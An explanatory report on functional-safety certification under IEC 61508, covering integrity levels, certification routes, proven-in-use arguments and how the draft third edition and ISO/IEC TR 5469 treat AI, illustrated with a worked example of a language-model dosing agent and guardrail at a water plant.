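# Functional-safety certification of software whose behaviour cannot be fully enumerated

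## Safety functions, integrity levels and certification

Functional safety deals with equipment that has to act to prevent an accident, such as a controller that closes a valve when the pressure in a reactor climbs too high. A dike around a chemical tank also makes a plant safer, but it falls outside functional safety because it is passive. In *Functional Safety*, a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Lundteigen (2026) reserves the term for active systems that use electrical, electronic or programmable parts to respond to hazardous situations. The central standard in the field is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998. It has seven parts, and anyone who claims compliance must follow the first four. Manufacturers use it directly, and committees have derived sector standards from it, including IEC 61511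 for the process industry and ISO 26262 for cars.

Before the 1980s, simple electromechanical relays carried out the logic of safety systems, and engineers found their behaviour fairly easy to understand and check. When programmable controllers arrived, Lundteigen recounts, many specialists questioned whether they belonged in safety systems. Program logic was harder to verify. It was also easier to modify, and each change might introduce new faults. The objection that has held up best is that a fault could stay hidden for a long time until some operating condition triggered it. Industry adopted the controllers anyway, because they could diagnose their own faults and handle plants too large for hardwired logic, and IEC 61508 came out of the effort to use them safely.

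### Hazards, demands and tolerable risk

A hazard is a potential source of harm. In Lundteigen's example of a washing machine, the hazards are the rotating drum and the water, and the hazardous event is the door opening while the machine runs. A safety function is an action that brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, with respect to one specified hazard. Locking the door until the drum stops would be one. A demand is an event that requires the safety function to act. In a chemical plant, the demand might be pressure rising above its limit. A transmitter measures the pressure, a safety controller runs the shutdown logic, and a valve closes. The three components perform the safety function together, so it fails if any of them fails when the pressure rises.

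Analysts begin with the equipment and its ordinary control system, before any protection is added. They ask what could go wrong, how often, and with what consequences. Malfunctions of the ordinary control system are a common source of demands on the safety system, so the standard treats the control system as a source of risk and the safety system as a separate addition.

Some risk always remains, and authorities, companies or society at large decide how much is tolerable, depending on the sector. IEC 61508 does not set this limit. Once the limit is expressed as a frequency ("an overpressure accident no more than once in so many years"), the required risk reduction is the frequency of the hazardous event without protection divided by the tolerable frequency. Safety functions must then provide that reduction, alone or together with other measures.

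### Two failure measures and four bands

IEC 61508 expresses the reliability of a safety function either as PFD, the average probability of dangerous failure on demand, or as PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour. Both count only dangerous failures, so they exclude a valve closing for no reason, which costs money but leaves the plant safe. A safety integrity level (SIL) is one of four bands on these scales, and the standard assigns it to a particular safety function, not to a device or plant as such. Each band in the table includes its lower bound but not its upper one.

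| SIL | PFD, low-demand operation | PFH, high-demand or continuous operation (per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The PFD scale is the easier one to picture. The University of Edinburgh's *ISO 61508 Development* (2024), a set of lecture notes, describes the typical case as a function that other systems call on infrequently and that should then move the equipment into a safe state. Lundteigen works through one with a PFD of 0.005, in the SIL 2 band. It may fail once in 200 demands. If demands come once a year, the hazardous event comes on average once in 200 years, since

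frequency of hazardous event = demand rate × PFD.

The reciprocal of the PFD, here 200, is the risk reduction factor.

The first column applies to functions in low-demand mode, which are called on no more than about once a year. The second covers high-demand mode, in which demands are more frequent, and continuous mode, in which the function runs as part of normal operation, as many do in machinery and railway signalling.

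Functions that face frequent demands need a different scale, as the example of a sticking valve shows. Suppose the valve sticks at a constant rate λ per year, and nobody notices until the next yearly test. On average it will be stuck for a fraction λ/2 of the time, which is its PFD. With one demand every ten years, the formula above gives a hazardous event frequency of λ/20. This is far lower than the rate at which the valve sticks, because the yearly test reveals most stuck valves before anyone needs them. With ten demands a year, the formula gives 5λ, or five accidents for every stuck valve, which is impossible if someone repairs the valve after the first accident. When demands come faster than tests, a demand reveals the fault, and the accident frequency settles near λ however many further demands there are. The useful measure for such a function is therefore the frequency of dangerous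 failure.

The exact line is a convention, but the two scales meet there. A function with a PFD of 10⁻³ and one demand a year allows one hazardous event in a thousand years, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Both figures are at the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3.

The bands also have a lower limit. The draft of the standard's third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), allows no target below 10⁻⁵ per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour for a single safety-related system, on the grounds that these figures are what fairly complex systems can achieve at present. Some industries exclude even SIL 4 as unrealistic, but railway signalling relies on it because it has few other systems to share the risk reduction.

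### Random hardware failure and systematic failure

When a corroded valve spring breaks, that is a random hardware failure. Nobody can predict when a particular spring will break, but across thousands of similar valves, springs break at a fairly steady rate, which engineers can use to calculate PFD or PFH. In *Concepts and Requirements*, Lundteigen and Rausand present the numerical bands of the SIL table as reliability measures for such failures.

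A systematic failure results from a fault in specification, design or code, and it recurs whenever the triggering conditions recur. If a programmer writes "greater than" where the specification has "greater than or equal to", every copy of the program contains the fault from the start, rather than developing it through wear, and will fail on the same input. Running a second copy therefore gives no protection against the fault, whereas a second valve in series gives good protection against a broken spring.

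One can still speak of a failure rate for software, because nobody knows when a triggering input will arrive. But measuring that rate requires knowing which inputs will arrive and how often, and then observing the software for long enough to see rare failures. According to the IEC draft, nobody can in general quantify the probability of systematic failure. The draft nevertheless says that developers may treat the target failure measure as achieved if the safety function meets all the requirements of the standard. For software, most of those requirements concern how people specify, write, check and change it.

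The draft bases this rule of acceptance on experience and judgement from industrial practice. It does not derive a failure rate, such as fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million hours, from a given set of development techniques. Someone who reads "SIL 3" on a piece of software learns how it was developed, but has to rely on the committee's experience for the claim that software developed this way fails as rarely as the band implies.

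Lundteigen defends the arrangement on practical grounds. PFD and PFH are useful for calculating reliability, but they leave out some kinds of failure, depend on uncertain data, and give an engineer no guidance on which programming language or review procedure to choose. The SIL provides that guidance by grading the effort required. Tables in IEC 61508-3, the software part of the standard, match techniques to levels. A strongly typed language, in which the compiler can check how a program uses its variables, is "highly recommended" at all four levels. Systematic or computer-aided checking of the error-prone parts of a language has no recommendation at SIL 1 and SIL 2 but is highly recommended at SIL 3 and SIL 4. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique has to explain why. Other tables also grade how thoroughly a technique must be applied. In the table for hardware and system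 design, project management is mandatory at every level, but low effectiveness is enough for SIL 1 and SIL 2, while SIL 3 requires medium and SIL 4 requires high.

The standard places these techniques within a development process that engineers usually draw as a V. Down the left side, developers turn the safety requirements into a software specification, an architecture, a design for each module and then code, checking the output of each step against its input. Up the right side, they test the individual modules, the assembled modules and the whole system. Validation means showing that the finished system meets its safety requirements in its intended use. The whole process depends on someone being able to write those requirements down.

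### Systematic capability and the three routes to it

A firm that makes controllers does not know which plants will buy them, so it cannot show that a controller meets the SIL of a function that nobody has yet designed. The second edition of the standard, IEC (2010), addressed this by introducing systematic capability, a rating from SC 1 to SC 4 of confidence that an element's systematic failures are rare enough for the matching SIL, provided that the buyer uses the element as its safety manual instructs. Training slides from SILMETRIC (2014) describe capability as a property of elements and systematic safety integrity as a requirement on the complete safety-related system.

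The SC rating lets an engineer build a function out of parts that other people have assessed. For a SIL 3 function, the engineer would normally look for elements rated SC 3 or better, since a weaker element limits the whole function. ABB, a manufacturer of control systems, lists the rating in its guide to SIL methodology as one of three conditions for any SIL claim. The other two are the target failure measure, which is the calculated PFD or PFH, and architectural constraints, which concern how many hardware faults the design can tolerate and what share of failures is safe. A function must meet each condition separately, so a low calculated PFD cannot make up for carelessly developed software.

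The standard recognises three ways to earn the rating:

- Route 1S is compliant development: the supplier builds the element from the start under the standard's requirements for avoiding and controlling systematic faults.
- Route 2S is proven in use: the supplier argues from documented past operation of a specific configuration that dangerous systematic faults are unlikely enough, subject to strict conditions on that record.
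- Route 3S is assessment of non-compliant development: for software that already exists and that nobody developed to the standard, an assessor judges whether the available documents, analyses and tests give enough assurance.

### Who certifies, and what a certificate covers

Many products need evidence of safety before authorities will let them onto the market, and manufacturers usually get it from an independent company. Lundteigen names exida and TÜV as two that are recognised internationally. TÜV is an association of German companies that includes TÜV Rheinland, TÜV SÜD and TÜV Nord. According to the foreword to its draft, the IEC provides no attestation of conformity and takes no responsibility for the services of certification bodies, so a finding that a product meets IEC 61508 is the certifier's own judgement.

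exida's *Back to Basics 14 Systematic Capability* describes two things the company looks for. The first is fault avoidance, meaning design procedures that should prevent errors. The second is fault control, meaning mechanisms in the product that deal with errors that got through, such as a diagnostic that detects incorrect execution of the software. Its assessors examine the design and the supplier's quality and safety management, and the company then issues a rating of SIL capability. How to judge software in this way is less settled than the certificates suggest. CASS (2023), which publishes templates for such assessments, says it produced a guide to IEC 61508-3 because assessors and software developers both need a clearer understanding of what the standard requires from them. Its earlier component templates had concentrated on hardware.

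The certificate comes with a safety manual. Lundteigen describes both for ABB's AC 800M, a process-plant controller certified by TÜV SÜD. The certificate covers the product's reliability and the work processes in the manual. The manual tells the buyer how to program the controller within the certified limits, which in effect limits the software to behaviour that people can check. Engineers may use function block diagrams, in which they connect prepared logic elements on screen, for functions up to SIL 3. They may also use structured text, a conventional programming language, up to SIL 3, but without loops. A third language, for step-by-step sequences, is allowed only up to SIL 2. The engineering tool enforces some of these rules and blocks programs that break them from loading.

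A component's certificate does not establish whether the plant is safe. According to the IEC draft, the standard can be applied to part of a safety function, but this gives no final SIL for that part. The plant's designers must still combine sensor, controller and valve, calculate the result and validate it on site. Under IEC 61511, an independent team carries out a functional safety assessment before start-up and repeats it at intervals during operation, for example every five years. As Lundteigen describes it, one or two people prepare for a few days, spend a day or two on the visit and interviews, and spot-check the main documents. A review of that size can show whether the team under review followed a sensible process. It is unlikely to find a single wrong comparison in the code, so it relies heavily on the process having caught such an error.

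Before changing a set point, altering a voting rule or upgrading firmware, the operator has to assess whether the change could compromise safety. The operator often has to go back to an earlier phase of the work, sometimes as far as the original hazard analysis.

### The third edition

The published edition of IEC 61508 is still the second, from April 2010. Lundteigen interprets it as not permitting artificial intelligence in safety functions. The IEC sent a draft of the third edition to its national committees for a vote in February 2025, and voting closed that May. The draft would allow some artificial intelligence by sorting software into technology classes. Its software part reached the final approval stage on 1 June 2026, according to *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, a catalogue entry from the Albanian standards body, DPS.

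Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, an entry in a commercial catalogue of standards, gives 13 November 2026 as the closing date of the final vote on Part 1. It still lists the edition as in development and reports no result, and the edition has not yet been published. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists the new edition as expected in early 2027, but other dates on that page are outdated.

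The software changes in Genorma's *IEC 61508-3 ED3* include a clearer separation between the SIL a function requires and the systematic capability (SC) an element has achieved, and new requirements for regression testing (repeating old tests after a change). The new text also incorporates a 2016 technical specification on reusing existing software and extends it to SC 3 and SC 4. Part 7 has a revised annex on "proven in use", according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3*. Until the IEC publishes the new edition, claims of compliance are based on the 2010 text.

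### A language-model agent at a water plant

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. It usually draws each continuation partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. A language-model agent is a language model that acts on the world by calling software tools over several steps. For example, it might read a sensor, look up a procedure and send a command to a pump. A guardrail is any mechanism meant to stop an agent's unsafe output or action before it takes effect. Some guardrails are simple, such as a fixed rule that rejects any dose above a limit. Others are language models that classify each command as safe or unsafe. In IEC 61508 terms, the agent takes the place of the ordinary control system, an unsafe command from it is a demand, and the guardrail performs a safety function. An assessor must decide how much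 credit the guardrail deserves, meaning how much risk reduction the safety argument can claim for it.

The example below uses invented numbers to illustrate the scale of the question. They are not estimates of how well current agents or guardrails perform.

An agent controls chemical dosing at a water treatment plant and sends 10,000 commands a year. One command in 1,000 would cause a dangerous overdose if the pumps carried it out. The guardrail therefore faces 10 demands a year, which puts it in high-demand mode. The operator and the regulator have agreed that an overdose may happen no more than once in 10,000 years. Spread over the 8,760 hours of a year, this comes to

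10⁻⁴ per year ÷ 8,760 hours per year ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour,

which falls in the SIL 3 band, close to its strict end.

If the guardrail is the only protection, the share of unsafe commands that it may miss is

10⁻⁴ per year ÷ 10 demands per year = 10⁻⁵,

or 1 in 100,000. Put differently, ten demands a year for 10,000 years make 100,000 demands, and the guardrail may let one of them through. Multiplying demand rate by miss probability is legitimate here even though it failed for the sticking valve. The valve breaks once and stays broken until someone repairs it, whereas a guardrail can miss one command, catch the next and miss a third, so every demand is a fresh chance of an overdose.

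The tolerable overdose frequency sets the guardrail's level at SIL 3, whatever the agent does. The figure of 10⁻⁵ also appears at the bottom of the SIL 4 range in the low-demand column of the SIL table, but that column does not apply to the guardrail because it assumes less than one demand a year. The permitted miss rate does depend on the agent. If one command in 100 were unsafe instead of one in 1,000, the guardrail would face 100 demands a year and could miss only one in a million. Whoever sets the guardrail's requirement therefore needs an error rate for the agent that holds for next year's commands as well as last year's.

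The example covers only overdose. A guardrail that blocked every command would meet the target but leave the water untreated. Untreated water is a second hazard and would need its own safety function.

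## What makes software behaviour impossible to enumerate

A fixed-rule guardrail at the water plant only has to compare each requested dose with a limit. If the dose arrives as a 16-bit number, it has 65,536 possible values, and a computer running a million tests a second can try them all in less than a tenth of a second. No tester could do this for the agent that requests the doses. Five properties prevent people from listing what software will do. The usual explanation for the agent is non-determinism, meaning that it may answer the same request differently each time, but plenty of deterministic software is also impossible to test exhaustively. The table applies all five properties to an operating system, an image classifier (a program that sorts pictures into categories such as "pedestrian") and a language model.

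| Property | Operating system | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many inputs to test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden state and timing | Severe | Slight | Slight in the model, severe in an agent |
| Random variation on identical input | Rare by design | Rare by design | Usual |
| No complete specification of correct output | In part | Yes | Yes |
| Change after release | Updates | Retraining | Updates, often by an outside supplier |

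### Too many inputs to test

The dose rule becomes harder to test as it uses more readings. Two 16-bit readings, such as dose and water flow, have 2³² or about 4.3 billion combinations, which the same computer can test in 72 minutes. A third reading raises the total to 2⁴⁸ and the time to nine years. A fourth raises them to 2⁶⁴ and about 585,000 years.

Some software has too many possible inputs to test one by one. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel and 256 levels for each value, can take 256¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ forms, a number with more than 362,000 digits. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible requests of exactly 1,000 tokens. An operating system has no fixed number of possible inputs, because it responds to sequences of any length, made up of key presses, network messages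 and program calls.

Size alone does not make software untestable, though. The dose rule treats every dose above the limit the same way, so a tester who has read the code can try values just below, at and just above the limit and be confident about the rest. But nobody knows in advance which pictures an image classifier will treat alike. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) describes changes to an image that people cannot see but that produce a vastly different output. A correct answer on one picture is therefore weak evidence that the classifier will be right about a nearly identical one.

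### Hidden state and timing

A program's output can also depend on data it stored earlier and on the order in which events arrive. Suppose two programs share a counter set to 5, and each has to add one. If the first finishes before the second starts, the counter ends at 7. If both read the 5 before either writes its result, both write 6 and one addition is lost. An operating system switches between programs many times a second, and two programs of only ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. A tester who repeats the same input may see the fault once in a million runs and assume it is random, although the same interleaving would reproduce it every time.

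An image classifier with fixed weights (the numbers set during training) processes each picture independently of earlier ones, so it has little of this problem. The same is true of a language model on its own, which computes its answer from the text it is given. An agent has the problem because that text grows with every tool call. The water-plant agent may request a dose that depends on a maintenance note from three weeks ago, a sensor reading and the result of a failed command, and a test that starts from an empty history will not reach that situation.

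### Random variation on identical input

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A separate routine converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token from them. The probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where zᵢ is the token's score and T, the temperature, is a setting. Suppose the agent is about to write a dose and only two tokens have a realistic chance, "5" with a score of 2 and "8" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1 the routine picks "5" in 73% of runs, and at 0.5 in 88%. At a temperature of zero, where the formula no longer applies, the routine simply takes the token with the highest score.

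This sampling is deliberate, and an operator who controls the model can switch it off. Some variation may remain, because computers round the result of each addition, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits and adds 0.4 to 100 rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 again gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101. The processors that run language models split very long sums into pieces, and how they split them can depend on how many requests they handle in one batch. On a shared server, that number depends on how many other customers are sending requests at that moment. The same request can therefore produce slightly different scores. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, the model may choose a different one and continue from a different text.

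Engineers can remove this effect too, by making the processors add in the same order whatever the batch size, but this usually makes the model slower. When the same request can produce different results, passing one test is weak evidence that the request is safe. If a request leads to an unsafe command in one run out of 1,000, a tester who repeats it 100 times has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. With a repeatable model, a single run shows what the model will do with that exact request, and developers can reproduce a failure and check that they have fixed it.

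Repeatability on one request does not show how the model will answer the other 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, and a small change of wording may still alter the answer. It also does not show which answer is right, or prevent the supplier from replacing the model next month. ISO/IEC observe that AI models are often deterministic and only seem probabilistic because nobody can check how they react to every state of a complex environment.

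Repeatability can also make a guardrail's misses cluster. In the water plant calculation, each unsafe command had an independent chance of being missed. But if the agent makes the same mistake ten times in the same circumstances, a repeatable guardrail will catch all ten commands or miss all ten. The average miss rate over many years may be the same, but a single gap in the guardrail could cause a run of overdoses.

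### No complete specification of correct output

Even if a computer could try every input, it would only produce a list of inputs and outputs. Someone would still have to judge whether each output is correct. Testers call the source of those judgements a test oracle.

An operating system's manual specifies much of its expected behaviour. It states what each call should return, although it may leave out how long the call takes or what happens when several things fail together. An image classifier has no such manual. Its developers collect labelled pictures, and ISO/IEC describe this choice of training data as a replacement for the specification. Their example is a requirement to detect all pedestrians on the road, which is hard to specify because someone has to define every kind of pedestrian, including a person in a wheelchair. Part of the task can still have an ordinary specification. Some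 sensor standards break down the detection of a person into measurable steps, such as requiring a set number of pixels to return a value within a stated tolerance. For the part that remains unspecified, the car industry has its own documents, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800.

For a language model the gap is wider, since people may ask it for almost anything. Nobody could write down the water-plant agent's correct response to every combination of readings, notes and alarms. Writing down one thing that must never happen is much easier, and the case for a separate guardrail depends on this difference. Still, even "no overdose" needs more detail than it seems to. A dose that suits a full tank may be dangerous in a half-empty one, so the guardrail needs data on the dose, the water level and whether the level sensor works.

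### Change after release

Any list of behaviours describes one version of the software. Operating systems receive updates, developers retrain classifiers, and the supplier of a language model may replace it while the operator's own software stays the same. An operator can also change an agent's behaviour by editing its instructions or giving it a new tool, without changing the model.

Engineers can often show that a change to one module of conventional software does not affect the others, but they cannot isolate the effects of retraining in this way. ISO/IEC explain that training data added to reduce one risk may also affect what the model learned about other risks. A team that retrains a guardrail to recognise chlorine overdoses would have to test again whether it still recognises acid overdoses.

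The environment can change while the software stays the same. ISO/IEC distinguish two forms of this. In data drift, the inputs no longer resemble the training data, for example because someone has replaced a sensor with one that has a different bias voltage. In concept drift, the right answer for the same input changes. For example, if a system learned the safe distance between a worker and a machine, and the factory then runs the machine faster, the learned distance is too short even though the sensor readings look the same.

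### How IEC 61508-3 makes conventional software analysable

An operating system or a plant controller can have most of these properties, yet engineers build safety functions on such software. Many techniques in IEC 61508-3 restrict what developers may write, leaving less behaviour to examine.

Modular design can reduce the number of input combinations that need testing. The dose rule with four readings had 2⁶⁴ combinations. Suppose its developers split it into two modules that each take two readings and return yes or no, and a third that combines the two answers. A tester now needs 2³² tests for each of the first two modules and four for the third, which take less than two and a half hours in all. This only works if the modules cannot affect each other in any other way. In many programming languages they can, because a pointer lets one piece of code change data anywhere in memory.

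Language subsets exclude features that can make software behaviour impossible to enumerate. The 2010 table on coding standards includes limits on pointers, interrupts and recursion (a routine that calls itself), and a ban on creating objects or variables while the program runs. With that ban, developers know before start-up how much memory the program uses and where its data are. Other entries deal with timing, by having the program repeat a fixed cycle with a guaranteed maximum duration or by assigning memory and processor time in advance. Designing software with little or no state reduces how much an output can depend on the program's history.

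Code written under these limits suits static analysis, in which a tool or a reviewer examines the program without running it. Control flow analysis traces the possible paths through the code, and data flow analysis finds errors such as reading a variable before setting it. Formal methods go further and prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. A proof that the dose rule never allows a dose above the limit covers all 2⁶⁴ combinations at once. The proof does not show that the specification is right, so it would not help if an engineer had entered the wrong limit.

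The tables also include measures of how thoroughly tests exercise the code. The strictest, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. If the rule blocks a command when the dose exceeds the limit or the sensor has failed, three tests are enough: neither condition true, only the first true, and only the second true.

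In an annex to TR 5469, ISO/IEC comment on how each technique in the 2010 tables applies to AI. They consider many of the techniques applicable, including black-box tests, impact analysis before a change and configuration management. They find coding standards applicable to the program libraries that run a model but very difficult to apply to the model itself, and formal proof hardly possible for a whole AI application. They add that structural coverage is possible for the code that describes a model, though less informative than for conventional code.

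A neural network's code consists largely of multiplications and additions that run in the same order for every input, so a single picture may exercise nearly every line. But the network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of weights, which line coverage does not measure. For the same reason, a certificate for the runtime, the software that executes a trained model, supports the claim that the arithmetic is correct but not that the model recognises an overdose.

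The 2010 table for software architecture lists artificial intelligence as a technique for correcting faults. The table makes no recommendation about it at SIL 1 and recommends against it at SILs 2, 3 and 4. Dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges its own software while running, has the same grades. ISO/IEC list both entries as under review. The entry on artificial intelligence concerns fault correction, so it does not directly settle whether a neural network may perform a safety function. The rest of the tables provide a stronger objection to such a network because they assume code that people can read and divide into parts.

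### The classes and usage levels of TR 5469

TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by technology class and usage level. ISO/IEC present this scheme as an example, not as a set of requirements. Class I covers AI that developers can build and review under existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. For Class III, no such methods are known. The usage level depends on what the AI does. The water plant examples in this table do not come from TR 5469.

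| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the water plant |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, able to make its decisions automatically | A language-model guardrail that blocks commands |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automatic decisions | A model that reports a possible fault in the guardrail's sensor |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A language model that writes the code of the dose rule |
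| B2 | Used only in development, without automatic decisions | A language model that suggests tests for the dose rule |
| C | Outside the safety function, with a possible indirect effect on it | The dosing agent |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it because of segregation | A model that drafts monthly reports on a separate computer |

The agent belongs at level C because its mistakes create the demands on the guardrail. ISO/IEC's example for level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. The level also covers AI that provides extra risk reduction, as long as its failure is not critical to the acceptable risk. The agent may not meet that condition, because in the water-plant calculation the guardrail's permitted miss rate depended on how often the agent errs. The safety argument therefore relies on the agent erring rarely, although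 nobody has assessed the agent as a protection.

Choosing a class is harder, because a single product can span several. ISO/IEC put the libraries beneath a neural network in Class I, if someone reviews them systematically, and say that deep learning models are more likely to be in Class II or Class III. A general-purpose language model that acts as an agent fits Class III at present, because its inputs have no clear boundary, its correct behaviour cannot be completely specified, and no accepted method shows how often it will request something dangerous.

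A language-model guardrail has a somewhat better case for Class II, because it watches for one hazard and its designers can restrict it to a few kinds of command with fixed fields. But the definition of Class II refers to the necessary risk reduction, so the guardrail's class depends on how much risk reduction it must provide. Additional tests might support a claim that it misses no more than one unsafe command in ten. The water plant example needs one in 100,000, which would put the same guardrail in Class III unless someone finds a much stronger method. The simple dose rule needs no class, since it contains no AI and its developers can follow IEC 61508-3 as usual.

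For Class III at levels A1 to C, ISO/IEC know of no suitable set of properties and methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently. A Class III guardrail therefore cannot be given credit, and the agent at level C has no recognised route. The existing concepts of risk reduction apply regardless of class only at level D. To move the agent to level D, the plant's designers would have to ensure that the protection is sufficient even if every command were unsafe, and that the agent cannot interfere with it. In the example, the protection would then face 10,000 demands a year instead of 10, and could miss no more than one in 100 million.

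The scheme also limits learning in operation to level D. From level A1 to level C, all learning is assumed to take place during development. A guardrail that adjusted its own weights after each incident would therefore fall outside the table, even if its developers could place the original version in Class II.

Class III consists of technologies that nobody yet knows how to assure, so a new method of analysis could move a technology into Class II without any change to the technology. ISO/IEC allow for this by qualifying their judgement with "at the time of publication", which was January 2024. Language models have become far more capable since then, but that alone does not move them to another class, because assuring a model that fails less often still requires a method for showing how rarely it fails.

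### Artificial intelligence in the third edition

The "software technology classes" of the third edition are the three classes of TR 5469. The catalogue summary of Part 4, which contains the definitions, lists all three among the IEC's additions. The edition contains little guidance on how to develop AI. In the foreword to the 2025 draft of the software part, the IEC limits its requirements on AI to references to outside guidance. The headings of the new annex on "data driven systems" concern software that engineers configure through parameters, rather than AI.

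The draft of Part 1 applies the standard as it stands to Class I. For Class II, the IEC adds the requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification that builds on TR 5469. The Class II requirements therefore depend partly on a document that was still in preparation in 2026. The period for votes and comments on the part of TS 22440 that contains examples of application closed on 10 April 2026, according to its ISO/IEC catalogue entry, *Artificial Intelligence*.

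The drafts are inconsistent about Class III. Part 1 leaves it out of the scope for software. The corresponding sentence in the IEC's comment draft of Part 3 names Class II and Class III together after a semicolon, with no verb to show whether the standard applies to them. It also runs two words together and gives clause numbers for the definitions that differ from those in Part 1, so an editing error is the most likely explanation. Summaries of the final text do not resolve this. Until the IEC publishes the text itself, developers have no sound basis for claiming that the third edition covers Class III software.

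A note in the draft of Part 1 allows a safety integrity level (SIL) to apply to the hardware that runs software of any class, including Class III. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise a SIL 3 computer running a language model. The rating would concern failures of the computer, but a buyer could easily mistake it for a rating of the model's decisions.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from 20 January 2027, software can count as a safety component. The regulation requires an independent conformity assessment for safety components whose behaviour evolves, fully or partly, through machine learning. Manufacturers of many other machines may assess their own products, but manufacturers of these components may not, even if they follow a recognised standard. Control systems of this kind must also keep the machine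 within its defined task and movement space, record data on safety-related decisions, and allow people to correct the machine at all times.

The meaning of "self-evolving" is open to argument. A guardrail that continues to learn from the plant's data clearly qualifies. A manufacturer might argue that a guardrail its developers trained once and then froze does not, because it evolved only before its release. If a guardrail does qualify, its manufacturer may have to find an assessor before ISO/IEC finish TS 22440, the document an assessor would most naturally use.

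## Proven in use as an argument from past operation

Suppose the water plant wants to run its dose rule on an operating system that thousands of other plants already use. The supplier did not develop the system under IEC 61508, but it has worked for years. Proven in use is the argument that such a record can replace compliant development. The argument applies to one element in one configuration. Its conclusion is that dangerous systematic faults in the element are unlikely enough for every safety function that uses it to reach the required SIL. The short definition in exida's *Proven in use* lists the evidence as operating hours, revision history, fault reporting systems and data on failures in the field.

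Popular software may have none of these. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a checklist for assessors, lets a supplier count only copies that an auditor can trace, such as licence sales or downloads. Blocks of untraceable licences do not count, because nobody knows whether anyone ran those copies. In *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, Loebl (2013) recalls reviewing, for the US nuclear regulator, a company's claim that its software had run for four or five decades without a failure. Such a claim is weak evidence until the company shows which versions ran, in what conditions, and how it would have learned of a failure.

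Prior certification differs from a proven-in-use argument because a certificate records an assessor's judgement of a particular release and need not rest on any operating data. The checklist tells assessors to compare the certified release, hardware and software tools with those in the new application, and warns that a certificate may not cover parts such as the networking software.

The argument has five premises:

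- The element has the same configuration as the one in the record.
- It will run in the same conditions, and the new application will use the same functions.
- The record covers enough operation for the SIL claimed.
- Somebody detected and reported every dangerous failure during that time.
- Where anything has changed, engineers have analysed the change and shown that the record still applies.

Graydon (2013), in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, describes proven in use as an argument by analogy that a product will work in a new situation because it worked in a similar one. He doubts that engineers know what makes two situations similar for most software. If they did, they could name the conditions under which the product works, show that the new plant meets them, and drop the analogy. Much of the work on the standard since 2010 has been an attempt to define this similarity.

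### The rules in IEC 61508

For a proven-in-use argument, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3, the software part of the standard, refers to clause 7.4.10 of Part 2, which covers complete systems with their hardware but excludes software. According to Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, the 2010 text also accepts past use that is only "sufficiently similar" to the new use. Ladkin belonged to a German committee that drafted stricter conditions that year.

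In July 2016 IEC published a technical specification, TS 61508-3-1, for proven-in-use claims at SIL 1 and SIL 2. IEC issues technical specifications when a subject is still developing or when members cannot agree on a full standard. Under TS 61508-3-1, the developer must document every combination of input data, order of execution and timing that will occur in the new use. Those combinations must have occurred in the previous use with the same relative frequency, and the hardware and the pattern of demands must be identical. The developer must also analyse and test the software element on its intended hardware, with a stated confidence for each test goal. IEC notes that these requirements may be difficult to meet for software that reads analogue data or a clock signal.

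The third edition extends these requirements to SC 3 and SC 4, so a supplier could use an operating record to support software for SIL 3 and SIL 4 functions, where the tolerable failure rates are lowest and the record is hardest to collect. IEC is also adding explanations and examples to Annex D of Part 7, which covers the statistics. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes the old annex's guidance as sparse and sometimes misleading, and reports that many developers simply put in their operating hours and read off a SIL.

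### Same configuration, same conditions

A supplier rarely leaves one version in the field long enough to collect the operating hours the argument needs. The 61508 Association lets suppliers pool hours from an unbroken series of releases, but only with a quantitative justification for treating them as one. It also describes a mixed strategy, in which the supplier argues from past operation for an old release, has an assessor examine the changes made since then (Route 3S), and develops all later changes under the standard (Route 1S).

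The buyer also has to check the version. *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, 2026), the common position of eleven nuclear regulators and technical organisations, requires plant operators to take practicable measures against changes made without a new version label. A supplier may also replace a conventional sensor with one that contains software, without the buyer noticing.

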